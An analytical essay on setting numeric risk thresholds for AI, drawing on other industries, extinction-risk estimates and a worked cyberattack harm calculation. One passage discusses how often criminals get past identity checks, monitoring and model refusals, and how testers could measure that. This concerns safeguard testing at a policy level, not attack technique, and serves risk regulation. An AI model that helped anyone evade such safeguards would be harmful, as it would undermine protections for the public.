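Other industries have many numeric risk thresholds that AI could copy. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, government agencies define acceptable risk and companies must demonstrate that they meet it. In AI, companies define both the acceptable risk and how to measure it.

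Their central contrast is sound, but they overstate how binding some of the older numbers are. For example, they present the NRC's figures for core damage and large releases as requirements on operators, but the core damage figure is only a benchmark, and the NRC abandoned the large release figure.

Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, collected criteria from many more fields and converted them to a common logarithmic scale. American design standards aim for a yearly chance of about one in 33,000 that an ordinary building fails gradually and without the damage spreading, and one in ten million that a hospital fails suddenly and the damage spreads. Airliners may suffer no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about three in a million a year for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours. The list mixes risks per year, per hour, per launch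 and per lifetime, so the figures are not directly comparable, and it does not separate binding limits from design targets. But it supports his main point, that many people accept much higher probabilities of human extinction than engineers accept of a building collapse.

In PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, argues that people would accept an extinction risk closer to one in 100 million per year. Published estimates of the actual risk are far higher. The first row below comes from New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*, and the range for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, comes from The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. The yearly figures assume that the risk is the same every year.

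| Estimate | Period | Yearly risk | Multiple of Russell's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, median of a 2023 survey of AI experts | 100 years | 0.05% | About 50,000 |
| 10%, Hinton's lower figure | 30 years | 0.35% | About 350,000 |
| 20%, Hinton's higher figure | 30 years | 0.74% | About 740,000 |

The survey asked what would happen if people built a superintelligence, and it counted permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10–25%, though that account gives no time period. Yann LeCun, a prominent researcher, considers an asteroid a greater danger than AI. Russell describes one widely quoted figure as a best guess.

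These estimates could persuade a legislature that the risk is too high, but they could not show whether a particular model meets a limit, because they cover the whole future of AI and give no probabilities for the steps leading to a catastrophe.

### A limit on cyberattacks, worked through

Cybercrime is a better test, because some data exists. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm that an AI model adds by multiplying three numbers for each kind of attack:

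expected harm = attacks per year × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. As a reference they use $1 billion a year, borrowed from the damage figure in California's SB 53, though the law applies that figure to a single incident. Suppose a government made it a limit:

1. An expected harm of $1 billion a year equals a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack, or a 10% chance of a $10 billion one.
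2. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use it through an ordinary public service.
3. One billion is about 1.5% of that. Safeguards would therefore have to cut the harm to 1.5% of what public access would cause.
4. If ten equally capable models shared the limit, each would have $100 million, or 0.15%.

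To demonstrate the 1.5%, a developer would need to know how often criminals pass its identity checks, evade its monitoring, get around the model's refusals, take over legitimate accounts or steal the model. Testers can measure some of these rates. If they make 200 independent attempts at a safeguard and none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1.5% of the time. If criminals needed only one of the five routes, the failure rate for each would have to stay below about 0.3%, and showing that would take about 1,000 attempts per route without a success. These results hold only if the testers are as skilled and persistent as real criminals.

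The $67.9 billion is much harder to demonstrate. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime would cost the world $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Because the result is proportional to this baseline, anybody can rescale it:

| Yearly cybercrime without AI | Harm added by public access | Share that safeguards may leave |
|---|---|---|
| $16.6 billion, the losses reported to the FBI in 2024 | $2.3 billion | 44% |
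| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $136 billion | 0.7% |

Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure only as a lower bound because many victims never report their losses. A developer under a binding limit would have a strong incentive to use this low figure.

The total also fits poorly with a limit on catastrophes, because about 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, fraud and common malware, in many attacks that are each far too small to be a catastrophe. The calculation leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If defenders stopped all of these common attacks, $18.25 billion would remain, still 18 times the reference.

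A limit on the probability of one very large attack would avoid counting small frauds, but it would be harder to check. A regulator would need about 300 years without such an attack to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance is below 1%.

### Whether the estimates could support a binding limit

A company cannot rewrite a limit set by a legislature or leave it undecided, as Anthropic did with its own threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so any precautions were voluntary. An earlier version of the policy had left the threshold undecided, and in February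 2026 the company dropped the category without setting one.

Thresholds defined in words also have measurement problems. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic has admitted that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower threshold for biological weapons. It also said that many models already meet the higher threshold if it is read literally, and that it would probably revise the wording.

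Supporters of guidance can answer that a binding limit would only lead companies to rewrite the calculation instead of the threshold. The permitted exposure in the table ranges from 0.7% to 44% depending on the baseline, and every row starts from a published figure. Similarly, a 50% change in one input doubled the Dutch safety distance for LPG tanks. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues more broadly for examining the assumptions behind seemingly precise claims about catastrophe. A company that lost a licence over such a calculation could also sue, and the regulator would have to defend inputs that Anterola and colleagues describe as their own assumptions. Zamalloa-Chion, who wants far stricter standards, also worries about rules that call for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

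Public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview exceeds $1 billion in every row of the table, even with the FBI's figure, so a limit could decide that case without an exact estimate. But a sensible developer would restrict access, and the answer then depends on the inputs. Access for vetted customers stays below the reference with the central baseline and is too close to the reference to judge near the top of the range.

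Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps. In a Delphi survey, experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. Such a survey could ask which hacking tasks a model would have to master before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points. The answers would connect a test score to a probability. So far the evidence is thin. Human experts had estimated only one of the nine attack scenarios that Anterola and colleagues considered, ransomware against a smaller firm. The researchers applied its probabilities to a different attack, the takeover of a whole network. Varying the two most uncertain steps moved the chance of success between about 5% and 12%, a modest range next to the tenfold range in the baseline.

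The structure of a risk model can matter more than the experts' estimates. Suppose an attack has several steps, two of which have a 10% chance of success. If attackers can try three independent routes for each of those two steps, the chance of success at each rises to 27%, and the whole attack becomes about seven times more likely to succeed, even though the estimate for each route is still 10%.

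Such a model can at least be checked against records for cybercrime, where the FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence too thin to propose any minimum threshold, and did not assign values to the number of attacks or the deaths they would cause.

The dispute is therefore largely about who bears the consequences when nobody can estimate the risk well. Under a binding limit with the burden of proof on the developer, a model whose risk nobody can calculate stays off the market. This could amount to a ban on models with much biological knowledge. A legislature might want such a ban, but should then enact it openly. Under non-binding guidance, the developer can release the model and explain the uncertainty. Current evidence could support a numeric limit for open public access to strong hacking tools, but hardly one for biological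 weapons or loss of control over AI.

### A binding limit on capability

A legislature could avoid the estimate by basing its limit on what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the 32-step attack at all. No model before 2026 had done so, and they argue that companies would find a yes-or-no result harder to dispute than a particular success rate. The trigger does not depend on the dollar figures, which explain why the ability matters.

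To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with the method it uses, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run could still decide the result. The number of runs also matters. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty. The rule therefore has to fix the number of runs, as the proposal recommends, and also the computing budget, because models succeed more often when they can work for longer.

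A capability limit also becomes outdated quickly. The 60% score on Cybench used as an example in early 2025 would no longer distinguish among the strongest models, which reached about 93% by 2026. Anterola and colleagues therefore add higher levels, including one for a set of 1,507 real software vulnerabilities, where the best model succeeded about 20% of the time. For automated AI research, they would measure whether progress speeds up beyond its earlier trend, without estimating harm.

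Independent testers could check the cyber trigger now, but nobody could enforce it across companies. SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework, so Anterola and colleagues look to the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to SB 53 for enforcement. The trigger also measures the hazard before safeguards. A risk limit would cap the residual risk that remains after them, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes from the hazard.

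### A binding duty with guidance figures

Zamalloa-Chion also argues that AI risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which is the British duty. Regulators could make the duty binding and publish figures as guidance. This design depends less on accurate estimates than a binding numeric limit does, because comparing two safeguards does not always require an accurate estimate of total risk.

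Suppose a developer has already cut the harm from its model to 1% of the level for public access. With a baseline between $100 billion and $1 trillion, the remaining harm is between $136 million and $1.4 billion a year. Another safeguard would halve that harm and cost $50 million a year. It would prevent at least $68 million in harm a year, so the developer should install it whatever the baseline is. If the safeguard cost $300 million a year, the decision would depend on the baseline.

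A court or regulator would still have to judge what is reasonable. British inspectors can often point to established good practice, but AI companies have had only a few years to develop any. New York's legislature passed a similar duty in the RAISE Act, but the governor's amendments removed it.

### A prescribed method of estimation

A government could also prescribe how companies estimate the risk and set the limit later. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same for the most severe AI risks. Regulators would then have estimates they could compare across companies before a disaster provided any data.

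A common method would also set the baseline for measuring each risk. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with that of tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Two developers with identical models could therefore correctly report different increases in risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) suggests Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the ones before it. Analysts can update the whole diagram when they learn more about one event, and outsiders can see which assumption produced the result.

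A prescribed method can preserve mistakes, as the Dutch failure frequencies did, and AI changes much faster than pressure vessels. The same AI system can also carry different risks for different users and settings, as *CENTRY* stresses, so a standard set of inputs would fit some uses badly. Touzet and colleagues want developers to revise their models as new tests and incidents come in. That would keep the estimates current, but developers could use the revisions to lower their own estimates, so the independent auditors would have to check the changes as well as the result.
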